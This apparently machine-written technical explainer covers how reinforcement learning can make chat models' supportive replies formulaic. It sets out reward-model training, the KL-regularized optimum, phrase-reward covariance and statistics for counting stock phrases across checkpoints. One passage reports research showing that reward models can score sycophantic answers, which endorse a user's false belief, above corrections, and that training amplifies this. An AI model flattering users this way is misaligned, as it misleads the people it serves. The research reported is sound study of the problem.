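# Measuring Stylistic Convergence of Supportive Language During Reinforcement Learning

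## What convergence of supportive language means and where it could arise

Supportive language is what a chat model writes to comfort, validate, question or advise a person who describes a difficulty. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automatic scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. As training continues, the answers can lose variety in their wording or structure, which is called stylistic convergence.

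In a hypothetical example, three people write to the same model. A widower says he still sets out two cups in the morning. A warehouse worker who has lost her job after eleven years asks whether to tell her landlord. A student has failed his anatomy exam for the second time and cannot face his parents. All three replies begin "I'm so sorry you're going through this," call the person's feelings completely valid, and end by suggesting a talk with a counsellor. The widower may well find his reply kind, but the warehouse worker's reply doesn't address her question about the landlord. A reader who saw only one of these replies would have little reason to call it formulaic, because the repetition is visible only when the replies are compared.

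Templated empathy is supportive language that reuses the same wording, or the same order of moves, across different people and problems. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same thing "canned empathy" and classes it as a verbal tic, a recurring pattern that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The paper cautions that a phrase must recur across comparable contexts to count as a tic, and that raw frequency alone is not enough to identify one, because a personal disclosure may call for reassurance. Saying "I'm sorry for your loss" to three bereaved people, for example, is not a tic.

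Released models do write answers with this structure. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem, calls the person's passion understandable, lists six strategies, the last of which is professional help, and ends with a reminder that well-being matters more than any game. Most of this structure could be reused for someone upset about an exam. The paper labels each stretch of such a text with one of ten tactics, which are supportive moves such as validation, paraphrasing, advice or a question. A template can therefore be a sequence of words or of tactics, and a model may vary the words while keeping the tactics in the same order.

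### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Given the widower's message, the policy might put a high probability on answers that open with "I'm so sorry", a lower one on answers that open by mentioning the two cups, and tiny ones on thousands of other openings.

In each round of training, the policy generates several answers to each prompt in a batch. It samples each word at random according to its probabilities, so answers to the same prompt usually differ. A grader gives each answer a numerical score. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, often with a penalty for straying far from the model that training began with. The next round samples from the updated policy. The trainer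 periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and anyone who has the checkpoints can later test each one on the same prompts.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on two small Qwen3 models in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 24 prompts from real conversations, and the grader scored all 192 answers. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rates each answer against the others in its group of eight. If five of the widower's eight answers open with "I'm so sorry" and score slightly above the other three, the update makes that opening a little more likely. If the same thing happens in the student's group, the update reinforces the opening again, because both groups train the same network. When the grader scores quality alone, no term in the calculation compares the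 widower's answers with the student's.

Narrowing can go unnoticed because variety is a property of a set of answers, so scoring answers one at a time can't detect its loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a policy can settle on a small region of possible outputs while the average reward rises and every single answer still scores well. A language model acting as judge could detect some of the loss if the trainer showed it a set of answers and asked about variety, but most standard training loops don't include this step.

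### Where the grader gets its standards

Many graders are reward models, and a reward model comes from preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the usual construction. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds an output that produces a single number, and trains the result on the pairs until the number tracks which answer people prefer. (RLHF, in their title, stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

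Reward model training treats each pair of answers as a classification problem. *HPS* (2025) gives the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model scores the chosen answer r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A gap of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. If chosen answers validate the seeker's feelings more often than rejected ones do, scoring validation higher is an easy way to reduce the loss.

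A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only from the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. An annotator who picks the answer with "your feelings are valid" in a thousand pairs has judged each time that it is better than one alternative, but she was never asked whether a thousand people should all hear that phrase. This kind of data therefore cannot teach a reward model to penalize repetition across people, however many pairs a developer collects.

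A developer can also train without preference pairs by taking the reward from a language-model judge or a simulated user. A judge scores an answer against written criteria. Zhan and colleagues used one to evaluate their finished models on six criteria, including validation of feelings, encouragement to say more and unsolicited advice, and a similar judge could supply the reward during training. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a user with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the policy, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 and wrote its next message. Each conversation ran for at most ten turns, and the reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

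This grader scores a whole conversation, so in principle it could penalize a supporter for repeating the same comfort three times. But it scores each conversation separately, so it cannot detect when the supporter gives a simulated widower and a simulated student the same comfort.

### Sameness within a prompt, across prompts and across turns

Per-prompt diversity is how much the policy's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, for example sixteen answers to the widower's message. Across-prompt diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ, for example one answer each to the widower, the warehouse worker and the student. Kirk and colleagues measured both using 500 prompts and 16 answers to each. For per-prompt diversity, they applied a diversity measure to each set of 16 answers and averaged the 500 results. For across-prompt diversity, they pooled the first answer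 to every prompt and applied the measure once to all 500.

A model's answers can be varied on each prompt and still be formulaic across prompts. Suppose a policy picks at random from four stock openings, whoever is writing. Two answers to the widower share an opening a quarter of the time, so sixteen answers to him look reasonably varied. But an answer to him and an answer to the student share an opening just as often, because the person's message has no influence on how the answer begins. An attentive supporter might always open with the two cups for the widower and with the parents for the student. Her openings fit the person, but the stock policy scores higher on per-prompt diversity because she always opens the same way for the same person. A team that tracked only that measure would conclude that the stock policy had no problem with templates.

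The across-prompt score also has a weakness. Answers about a funeral and answers about an exam contain different nouns, which alone raises the measured variety, even when the apology, validation and referral match word for word. Kirk and colleagues found that across-prompt scores were higher than per-prompt scores for most of their measures and models, as expected when inputs differ. Finding a shared frame requires looking at the parts of an answer that do not depend on the topic, or at the order of tactics.

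In a conversation, a model's successive turns can also resemble each other. When the widower writes back that evenings are the worst, the model validates, informs and advises, and it does the same when he adds that his daughter has stopped calling. Zhan and colleagues measure this with stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one supporter turn appears again in the next. It was between 0.50 and 0.56 across three older chat models, compared with 0.27 for human supporters. A tactic used in nearly every turn will have high stickiness just because it is frequent, so they also plot how often each tactic appears when the previous turn lacked it. Whether the previous turn used the tactic made little difference for human supporters and a large difference for the models. A set of single-turn answers would not reveal this repetition, however many prompts it covered.

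### Formulaic at one moment, or becoming so

Everything so far could describe a model at a single point in time, but convergence is a change. Detecting it takes at least two checkpoints from the same run, given the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested six released models and found strong templates in their answers. This establishes that those models were formulaic when they were sampled, but not whether training made them more so.

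Convergence is a change during training, so measuring it requires comparing the final model with an earlier checkpoint. Suppose that at the end of training, 70 of 100 test answers open with the same sentence. If 70 did at the start, the model is formulaic but has not converged. If 20 did, it has converged a great deal. If 90 did, training has reduced repetition that was already there, and a critic who read only the final answers would wrongly blame training for it. A comparison with people cannot replace the earlier checkpoint. Human supporters might share an opening in 10 of 100 answers, but knowing this would not show which of the three changes had occurred.

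Two successive releases from one company are also a poor substitute, because they usually differ in pretraining, data and method all at once. Convergence may even decrease from one release to the next. Gueorguieva and colleagues' template fitted the newer of their two Qwen models less well than the older one, though the two models answered different sets of posts.

Measuring how reinforcement learning changes supportive language requires a checkpoint from just before that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the openly released Olmo 3 models through each stage of training after pretraining. In the models that reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity (how much answers to one prompt differ in meaning). Reinforcement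 learning then restored about 4 percentage points. A researcher comparing only the base and finished models would have seen a large fall and could easily have attributed it to reinforcement learning. The study's tasks ranged from summaries and code to stories but did not include emotional support, and its reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers a program could check, so the small effect may not carry over to a run that rewards comfort.

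### Four candidate sources

Once a researcher has established that a policy converged, there are four places to look for the cause.

Preference data may favour the template, either because annotators like it or because the rejected answers are so poor that even a stock reply is better. Raters in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study liked it, scoring model answers as more empathic than human ones.

The grader itself may be biased toward certain phrasings. A reward model can score a phrase higher than the preference pairs justify, and a judge or simulated user may have such a bias even when no preference pairs are involved.

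The template may already be present in the starting model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the pretrained model typically serves as both the initial policy and the reference for the distance penalty, so its biases can persist to the end of training. An inherited template is not convergence by itself, but the optimiser can amplify it, because an opening that already appears in five answers out of eight has far more chances to be rewarded than one that appears in none.

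Optimisation may narrow a model's output even when the grader is fair and the starting model is varied. According to the analysis in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), when annotators disagree, the usual training objective produces the majority's choice far more often than the majority's share would warrant. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) shows that, in a simplified mathematical setting, common algorithms lose diversity without a penalty for departing from the starting model, and that even with the penalty, the final policy cannot be more diverse than the initial one. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that some trained models ended up appending irrelevant platitudes to each answer.

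Kirk and colleagues' design shows how one might separate two of these sources. They trained a policy with their reward model and also used the same reward model to select the best of 16 answers from the supervised model. On summaries of Reddit posts, selection kept across-prompt diversity about the same or raised it on two of three measures, while reinforcement learning lowered it somewhat. The reward model alone therefore does not explain that drop.

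The grader and the preference data are much harder to separate, and asking which of them a bias comes from is often a badly posed question, because a reward model is trained on preference pairs. If the pairs favour "your feelings are valid", a reward model that learns them accurately will favour it too, and an investigator will find the bias in both. Replacing the pairs also means training a new grader.

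The pairs also don't fully determine the grader. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the two families when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers are very different from a paragraph of comfort, but a grader that favours words of affection before it is trained on any pairs could plausibly favour them when it scores condolences too, and auditing the pairs would not reveal why.

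The grader can also influence the data. In one line of the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, a GPT model had judged some of the preference pairs, so part of the data was the stored output of an earlier grader. Removing preference pairs does not separate the two influences. Wang and colleagues used none for their reward, yet they describe policies trained without a written reasoning step as drifting towards lines like "You're not alone". Both the simulated user that scored those lines and the policy that wrote them were language models with their own training histories.

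## Why optimising a reward narrows phrasing

The usual objective combines the grader's score and the penalty for straying from the starting model in one quantity, which training tries to make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, such as the widower's message, and y is a complete answer to it. π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model, so π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y. The grader's score is r(x, y), and E is the average over answers sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement.

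For each prompt, exactly one distribution maximises this objective:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this by rearranging the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where only the second term depends on the policy π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower.

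A very large β leaves the starting model unchanged, and as β approaches zero the policy produces only the highest-scoring answers. A large β therefore protects variety, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also keeps the policy close to a model whose answers people like less.

### What a small preference does

Suppose the starting model opens 20% of its answers to the widower with "You're not alone in this", and the grader scores those answers 0.5 higher than the rest. This preference is mild, since under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 0.5 means that people choose the answer with the stock opening in 62% of comparisons.

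The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e¹, about 2.7, which gives odds of 0.68 and a share of 40%. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the share is 97%. The chance that two independent answers to the widower both open this way is then 95%, up from 4% at the starting odds.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so answers to the widower will come to resemble answers to the student only if the grader favours the same opening for both. If it favoured a different opening for each, per-prompt diversity would fall just as sharply, but the two sets of answers would stay different.

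### Covariance with the reward

The same formula yields a test that a team can run on any phrase. Let g be 1 if an answer contains the phrase and 0 if it does not, and write λ for 1/β. The phrase's expected frequency at the optimum is the sum of g · π₀ · exp(λr) over all answers, divided by the sum of π₀ · exp(λr). Differentiating by λ brings down a factor of r in each sum, and the quotient rule gives

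d E[g] / dλ = E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r] = Cov(g, r)

with all averages taken under the optimal policy at the current λ. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the same identity for a general feature. As optimisation pressure grows, a phrase spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. For a phrase with share p whose answers score Δ higher on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ. In the widower example it develops as follows:

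| 1/β | Share of the stock opening | Covariance with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% | 0.080 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.103 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.120 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.114 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.013 |

Growth is fastest when about half the answers use the opening. It is slow near the end because few answers still lack the opening, so a low covariance late in training can mean that nearly all answers already use it.

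A team can estimate the covariance by sampling several answers per prompt from a checkpoint, marking which contain the phrase, and scoring them all with the grader. It should compute the covariance within each prompt and then average across prompts. Answers to messages about bereavement might both score higher and contain condolences more often. Pooling all the answers would then show a positive covariance even if, for any given message, answers with condolences scored no higher than answers without them.

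A feature's covariance with the reward, measured only on the starting model, can wrongly predict whether training will make the feature more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the total change in a feature's frequency equals its covariance with exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z(x). This is close to Cov(g, r)/β when optimisation is weak, but under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of answers. Answers without it all score 0.2, while 99% of those with it score 0 and 1% score 3. Answers with the phrase score lower on average, and at β = 1 its share falls to 19.6%. At β = 0.5 its share rises to 46%, and most of those answers are ones that score 3. Measuring the covariance again at each checkpoint would catch the reversal.

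### Phrases the grader ignores, and phrases the model never writes

A phrase whose presence is statistically independent of the score keeps its starting frequency at every β. If it becomes more common anyway, the cause lies outside this formula. But a phrase that doesn't itself affect the score can still change in frequency if it is correlated with something that does. If "I hear you" occurs mainly in long answers and the grader gives long answers higher scores, the phrase's covariance with the score is positive, and both the phrase and long answers become more common.

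Each answer also has only one opening, so when one opening becomes more common, others must become rarer. Suppose the other 80% of answers to the widower split into 40% that begin "That sounds hard", 30% that mention the two cups and 10% that do something else, all with equal scores. At β = 0.1, these shares fall to about 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%. The ratio is still 4:3:1, but the most personal opening, which mentions the two cups, has almost disappeared even though it scored no lower than "That sounds hard".

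Frequent phrases can also become more frequent if raters like familiar text, because the reward then partly follows the starting model's probabilities. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the starting model's log-probability to the reward is equivalent to changing its sampling temperature, which in this case makes common text more common.

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models give almost any string some probability, so what matters in practice is how small it is. If the starting model writes an opening once in a million answers, the grader would have to score it about 1.2 points higher than the stock opening for the two to become equally likely at β = 0.1. The run would also have to sample that opening, which would happen about once in 5,000 steps at the 192 answers per step that Zhan and colleagues used.

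Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar limit. They gave two open model families 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, and tested checkpoints from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning brought the models to a distribution that some prompts could already elicit from the base model, and the later preference and reinforcement learning stages mostly concentrated probability on the same options. This concentration did not appear when the task was to choose a number from 1 to 500. Free-form comforting replies have far more than 500 options, so the result is at most a reason to search the starting model for a template before attributing it to the reward.

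### When does the optimum count as collapse?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, asked whether the optimal policy reproduces the preferences in the reward. Without a KL penalty, it doesn't. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the reward model records this accurately, maximising the reward produces that answer every time. With the penalty, each answer's share is proportional to its share under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. These shares match people's preferences in general only when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split.

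In the widower example, the stock opening has a probability of 29% when β = 1, well below the 62% of comparisons it wins, and far above 62% when β = 0.1. Depending on its strength, the penalty can keep a popular phrase below its win rate or let it rise above it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability and the trained policy does the same, even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly.

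They assume a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution and an optimiser that finds the exact maximum. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model very often put almost all of the pair's probability on one answer. They suspect answer length is the cause, because each added word lowers a text's probability. This weakens the case for applying their extreme result to phrases. A stock opening appears in thousands of different answers, so its total share can be a moderate 20% even when any two of those answers differ enormously in probability.

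One remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability. Without the penalty, applying the bonus to all answers gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) of over 2,300, against about 7 with the standard method. The bonus therefore had to be limited to answers to which the starting model already gave a reasonably high probability. With that limit, divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B.

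GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, arguing that at common settings a narrow policy is the correct solution to the problem developers pose. Under the same assumption of perfect optimisation, the logarithm of the probability ratio between any two answers ends up equal to its starting value plus the reward difference divided by β. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that was equally probable at the start. In Wang and colleagues' scoring scheme, the reward differs by 0.1 when a simulated user's emotion score ends at 80 instead of 70.

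Yet *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The two results are compatible. The proof establishes only that every answer the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero, and a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is the useful one for someone reading the model's answers, since it requires all the high-reward answers to have a high probability. Their title still overstates the case a little, because the same formula gives a varied optimum when β is large relative to the differences in reward.

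### From annotators' choices to the model's behaviour

Shapira and colleagues extend the analysis back to the preference data. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but their covariance theorem holds for any bounded feature of an answer, so it also applies to the use of a stock phrase.

A reward model can learn to score a feature higher only from mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, answers with the feature receive a higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of winning mixed pairs are positive. A phrase can be favoured in most mixed pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if it has a 55% chance of winning each of nine pairs and a 5% chance of winning the tenth, its average log-odds are negative. If Bradley–Terry fits only roughly,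 answers with the feature still receive a higher average reward when their average log-odds exceed a bound that depends on the fitting error.

They tested the prediction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the best-scoring of several sampled answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as predicted. Most of the evidence comes from this selection test, which does not change the model's weights. For reinforcement learning, they compared one trained checkpoint with its supervised predecessor and found that the trained checkpoint was more sycophantic, but they did not separate the prompts where agreement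 scored higher from the rest. Neither test included prompts that asked for comfort.

### Where training departs from the optimum

Real runs stop before reaching the optimum, and continuing to it would improve the objective little. By the rearranged formula, a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β times the policy's divergence from the optimum. In the widower example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the stock opening 97% of the time, but a policy that uses it 60% of the time already achieves two-thirds of the possible gain. The final share of responses with the stock opening therefore depends heavily on when the trainer stops.

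Training can also narrow a policy further than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random 1 or 2, with equal reward for either. The formula predicts that the model will keep its starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. When they adjusted the reward so that the optimum gave both answers equal probability, many runs produced them about equally often.

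*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which training narrows a model's answers more than the reward requires. In an idealised model of training with equal rewards and no KL penalty, the correct answer that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability, even though the reward doesn't favour it. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. A policy's limited flexibility can also add to the loss of variety. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that chose each token from the previous one alone lost nearly all their variety from eight random starting models, although the same family contained policies much closer to the target distribution.

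A narrower optimum does not necessarily reduce every measure of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on open-ended conversations with a learned reward model. With GRPO, the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50 on their scale, while its semantic variety fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

All of these results take the reward as given. An advantage of 0.5 for "You're not alone in this" might exist because lonely people find the sentence comforting, or because the grader associates it with longer answers. The formula predicts the same 97% in both cases. Shapira and colleagues can trace a reward gap to annotators' choices, but they can only conjecture about why annotators made those choices. One conjecture is that raters favour whatever feels more supportive.

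## Counting phrases in released models and training samples

Theory predicts how far a stock phrase should spread under a given reward. A team can measure how far it has spread in a real run by giving each checkpoint the same prompts, sampling answers under the same settings, and recording the share that contain the phrase. The same method works on a released model, but it can't show how the share changed during training.

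### Collecting comparable answers

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied this design to the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. They gave every checkpoint the same mathematics problems, fixed the sampling settings within each series, and matched all spellings of the word. In one Olmo 3 run, reinforcement learning raised the word's rate from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 17.0 at step 1,900. The rate then fell to 12.4 by the final checkpoint, so testing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the peak.

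The prompts have to stay the same because phrase rates depend heavily on them. In the same model, "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens on school arithmetic problems, but only from 0.03 to 0.22 on exam questions that came with worked examples. Testing the early checkpoint on the arithmetic and the late one on the exam would have shown a fall from 4.62 to 0.22. Even one added word can change the results. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) searches answers for seven kinds of phrase, and one trained model's answers matched 3.9 of them on average, or 4.9 when the cue "Alright," was added.

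For supportive language, the prompts should describe many different difficulties, and the team should keep them out of training. Researchers who sample a released model should record the date. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services on 25 September 2026 without changing its name, so samples from before and after that date come from different models. They also advise counting phrases in final answers separately from those in written reasoning, which the person seeking support may never read.

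Kou and colleagues also examined 18 runs whose starting models almost never wrote "wait". In 17 of them, the word's frequency was below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens after reinforcement learning. When the starting model already used the word, two released training recipes multiplied its frequency, but a run without a KL penalty did not. This fits the expectation that reinforcement learning mostly spreads phrases a model already uses. However, "wait" serves a function in mathematical solutions, and comforting phrases may behave differently.

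### Building the phrase list

Some phrases can go on the list from the start because users have complained about them. OpenAI's release announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives two examples from the preceding model, "Stop. Take a breath." and "you're not broken, and it's not just you", the second of which opened a reply to someone asking why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. OpenAI says the new model uses such phrasing less but publishes no rates, so the announcement can't show how common the phrases were.

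A list of known phrases will miss new ones. To find those, the team can count every word and short sequence of words (an n-gram) in the answers from two checkpoints and look for those that became much more frequent. Ranking them by the ratio of the two frequencies works badly, because a word that appears four times in the later answers and never in the earlier ones has an infinite ratio.

A standard remedy is the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, which adds a small imaginary count to every word before comparing:

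δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₀ + α) / (n₀ + α₀ − y₀ − α)]

Here y₁ is the word's count in the later answers and n₁ is the total number of words in them, while y₀ and n₀ are the same quantities for the earlier answers. α is the word's imaginary count, and α₀ is the sum of α over the whole vocabulary. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses the same α for every word. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) sets α from the word's frequency in a large background corpus, so a common word needs a bigger difference in counts to stand out. The variance of δ is roughly 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₀ + α), and dividing δ by the square root of its variance gives a z-score.

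Suppose each checkpoint produces 200,000 words and α is 0.5. "Valid" rises from 150 uses to 450, and "lighthouse" from 0 to 4. The log-odds ratio is 1.1 for "valid" and 2.2 for "lighthouse", so "lighthouse" would rank higher by that ratio alone. But the z-scores are 11.7 for "valid" and 1.5 for "lighthouse", because four uses are little evidence.

This calculation still treats each use of a word as independent. One answer about a lighthouse keeper could use "lighthouse" twenty times and push it up the list. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids this by applying log-odds to the share of documents that contain a word, which measures how widely people use it. A topic shared by several prompts can also mislead. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853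 medical abstracts. "Radar" was 2,590% more frequent in the version trained on human preferences than in the base version. Several abstracts were about radar, and only the preference-trained version carried the word into its continuations.

That large relative rise may also mean little, because the base version used "radar" only 0.6 times per million words, which is one or two uses in a corpus of 2.3 million.

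The team should also look for phrases that have become rarer. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares phrase rates per million tokens after two kinds of training and finds that GRPO reduced connecting phrases such as "This gives," below the rate of a smaller model. In supportive language, the phrases that disappear might be the ones that mention the two cups.

### Comparing with human text

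The reference can also be human writing. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model and divided each phrase's frequency by its frequency in a mixture of Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. For single words, they used general word-frequency data instead. In Gemma 3 12B's stories, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent as in the human data, and the trigram "heart hammered ribs" (small words removed) about 1,200 times. When comparing models, they counted a pattern only if it arose from at least three prompts, so that a character's name from one story wouldn't dominate the list.

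They applied the method to 67 models and listed the 40 most overused trigrams for each. "Voice barely whisper" appeared on 68.7% of these lists. Phrases overused by this many models are unlikely to come from one developer's reward, which is another reason to examine the starting model.

Paech and colleagues' procedure needs two changes before it can be used on support. First, the human text should be support messages, because they point out that the overused phrases depend on the kind of writing, and a novel contains few condolences addressed to the reader. Second, the team should keep the stop words that Paech and colleagues removed. Common stop-word lists include "you", "not", "in" and "this", so removing them reduces "You're not alone in this" to "alone".

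Comparing a model with human text measures something different from comparing it with an earlier checkpoint, but both comparisons may pick out many of the same words. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the preference-trained Llama used significantly more than the base version did, and it also used 813 of these significantly more than the human abstracts did. The two Llama versions also differ in instruction tuning and safety training, and the preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The overlap is therefore stronger evidence for the counting method than for any claim about which training stage caused the overuse.

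### A worked example

Suppose a phrase appears in 60 of 1,000 answers at the start of training and in 310 of 1,000 at a later checkpoint. Its share has risen from 6% to 31%, or 25 percentage points. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the rise is

√(0.06 × 0.94/1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69/1,000) ≈ 0.016

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

That interval is right if the 1,000 answers come from 1,000 prompts. If they come from 100 prompts with 10 answers each, it is usually too narrow, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, either all ten answers to a prompt contain the phrase or none do, so ten answers give no more information than one. If six prompts elicit the phrase at the start, and the same six plus 25 others elicit it later, then 25 of the 100 prompts have switched completely and 75 have not changed.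 The interval calculated from those 100 changes is about ±8.5 points.

Real data will usually fall between these cases. The analyst can calculate the change in the phrase's share for each prompt and see how much the 100 changes vary. If answers to the same prompt were no more alike than answers to different prompts, chance alone would give the changes a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the interval would again be ±3. If the phrase has become far more common in answers to some kinds of message than in answers to others, the standard deviation might be 30 points, which gives an interval of about ±6.

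A bootstrap also produces a confidence interval, but with fewer assumptions. The analyst draws 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recalculates the rise, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kou and colleagues resampled whole problems this way. For estimating how common a phrase is, 1,000 prompts with one answer each are a better use of the same budget, but measuring per-prompt diversity requires several answers to each prompt.

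None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Kou and colleagues note that each open series they followed comes from a single run, so their intervals reflect only the sampling of answers. A second run with a different random seed might converge on a different phrase.

### Length and long lists

Longer answers are more likely to contain any given phrase. Suppose that at every checkpoint, each stretch of 100 words has a 6% chance of containing "that makes sense". Then 6% of 100-word answers will contain it, as will 31% of 600-word answers. Longer answers could therefore account for the whole rise in the worked example.

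One check is to count phrases only in the first 100 words of each answer, and another is to compare answers of similar length. Counting uses per 1,000 words also helps, but this rate is misleading for openings, which occur at most once per answer. If every answer begins with "I'm so sorry" and the average length doubles from 200 to 400 words, the rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 words even though every answer still begins with the phrase. It is safest to report the share of answers containing a phrase, its rate per 1,000 words and the average answer length together.

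Testing a long list of phrases also produces false positives. If a team tests 20,000 n-grams at the usual 5% level and training has changed none of them, about 1,000 will appear to have changed. Wu and colleagues recommend discovering phrases on one sample and testing them on another. The team could search for n-grams in the answers to half its prompts, choose the 40 most striking, and test only those in the answers to the other half. Their measured increases will probably be smaller in the second half, because the search tends to select phrases whose increases were inflated by chance.

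Forty tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method, which Kou and colleagues use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on. Once one fails, that phrase and all the remaining ones count as unproven. The rise from 60 answers to 310 would pass easily. A rise from 60 to 85 has a p-value of about 0.03, so it would pass only if the other 39 phrases had already passed.

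### Frequency and need

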